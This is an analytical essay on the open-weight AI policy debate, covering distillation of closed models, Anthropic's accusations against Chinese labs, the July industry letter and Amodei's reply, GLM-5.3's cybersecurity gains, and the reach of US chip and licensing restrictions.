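OpenAI has released several closed models since July, including GPT-6 Astra, so the scores in the table no longer describe the gap. In October Lambert still named K3 and GLM-5.3 as the open-weight models ahead of Meta's Muse Spark Open. Epoch AI's average of about four months is a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability, but the gap varies with the kind of work. The estimate also compares only released models, and the leading laboratories usually have better ones they haven't released.

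### What distillation takes from a closed model

A company can keep its weights private and still give away some of their value, because others can train their own models on the answers it sells. This kind of training can be very effective. In DeepSeek's test on a Qwen model, fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1 improved the model far more than reinforcement learning did.

Buying a similar set from a leading closed model would be cheap. At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 answers would total 4 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at Fable's price of $50 per million. Anthropic would earn that but lose part of an advantage that had cost far more to create. However, the buyer would need a strong base model, and closed providers often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which makes their answers less useful for training.

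In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, about four times the number of examples in DeepSeek's set. But Anthropic could only count the requests, not measure how much the answers affected anyone's model, and it competes with all three companies.

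Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a statement published by Anthropic that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Lambert and Brand emphasise other explanations. They think Chinese developers have obtained many more chips over the past year and have begun to buy more training data. They also describe research teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on making one model good. Lambert suspects these companies get more from each dollar than American ones, though he isn't sure why.

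These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the published evidence how much each contributed. Training on Claude's answers doesn't account for a more efficient attention mechanism, but the answers could be part of K3's "data recipes". Outsiders could look for them if Moonshot published its training data. To measure their effect, someone would have to train the same base model with and without them.

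American companies use distillation too. Fortune reported that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need secret accounts or Moonshot's servers. The dispute is therefore mainly about whose outputs a company uses and whether it has permission.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

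According to Amodei's statement, reports in late July suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a large group of companies responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The letter does not mention China. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, that competition lowers costs, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they accept that nobody can recall published weights, but say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to fund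 computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Amodei replied on 27 July, partly because some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks the danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, and that a model trained in secret for an army might be the worst case. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but doubts that a ban on legitimate American businesses would stop the attackers.

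| Question | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open-weight models? | no | no |
| What should it do about distillation? | use targeted rules against unlawful cases | act against industrial-scale operations |
| Should it restrict chip sales to China? | not discussed | yes, and stop smuggling |
| Should it require safety tests? | not proposed | yes, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
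| Do open weights help defenders more than attackers? | yes | perhaps the opposite |

So the two sides agree about the proposal that started the argument. They differ mainly over compulsory testing and who gains most from open weights.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to everyone who runs these models. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Baseten need models to host, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google were the three companies Moonshot approached about K3. Interconnects AI, Lambert's publication, signed the letter, as did Brand's employer. Anthropic sells access to closed models at more than three times K3's price, and both chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposes the ban, which he says would protect American AI companies from competition.

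### Attackers, defenders and GLM-5.3

Z.ai soon gave both sides new evidence. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and security work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The model had become much better at finding flaws in software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of requiring organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting such flaws.

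Registration weakens the claim that defenders need open weights, because a bank or a hospital can apply to use a closed model that is at least as good. But it helps only defenders whom the provider accepts, and they then depend on that provider. Downloading an open model may be easier for volunteers who maintain a widely used program, or for a foreign government that doesn't want to describe its weaknesses to an American company.

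How GLM-5.3 acquired its new skills matters more for testing. Z.ai said it used the same 700-billion-weight base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, and that all the gains came from further reinforcement learning and artificial practice tasks. GLM-5.2 had been available under the MIT licence since June, so anyone with enough compute and skill could have trained similar abilities into it. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed those abilities. This supports OpenAI's approach with gpt-oss, which it fine-tuned for dangerous tasks before testing. Compulsory tests that measured only the released version of a model would miss the same risk.

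Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights probably depends on the field. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often publish a fix within days, and the same model may help write it. In biology, Amodei argues, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. That comparison is convincing for cybersecurity but much less so for pandemics.

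### What US restrictions can reach

The US government can control a company's contracts more easily than its downloads. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government stop Americans from using weights they had simply downloaded. The law might treat the download as an exempt transfer of information. A company hosting GLM-5.2 needs no dealings with Z.ai beyond accepting the MIT licence.

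K3's licence changes this, because a large American host has to sign an agreement with Moonshot. The Commerce Department has a little-used power to block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it finds a security risk, and an agreement to share revenue is plainly a transaction. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make the agreement illegal. Interconnected sums up the problem as "With revenue comes regulability". Moonshot could avoid it by dropping this requirement, but would then lose its share of the revenue.

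Blocking those agreements would hurt Moonshot and deprive American customers of a cheap model, but it wouldn't remove K3 from circulation. Hosts in other countries could still sell it, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could still run it. Similarly, a US testing law could stop an American company from hosting an untested model, but not a company in Beijing from uploading one. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

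Restrictions on chips take effect before a model exists. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Moonshot's trouble in serving its customers suggests that the shortage is real. But Lambert and Brand believe that smuggling has increased a great deal, and Lambert says Chinese companies also get round the rules by using chips in places such as Malaysia. Controls therefore have to cover rented computing abroad as well as shipments to China. Even then, Chinese developers can use domestic chips. LongCat, a recent Chinese model, was trained entirely on them, according to its developer, and Brand thinks this is very likely true. Chinese developers can also make better use of the chips they have, as Moonshot did with K3. If its new methods really are 2.5 times as efficient, they would make up for losing 60% of its chips.
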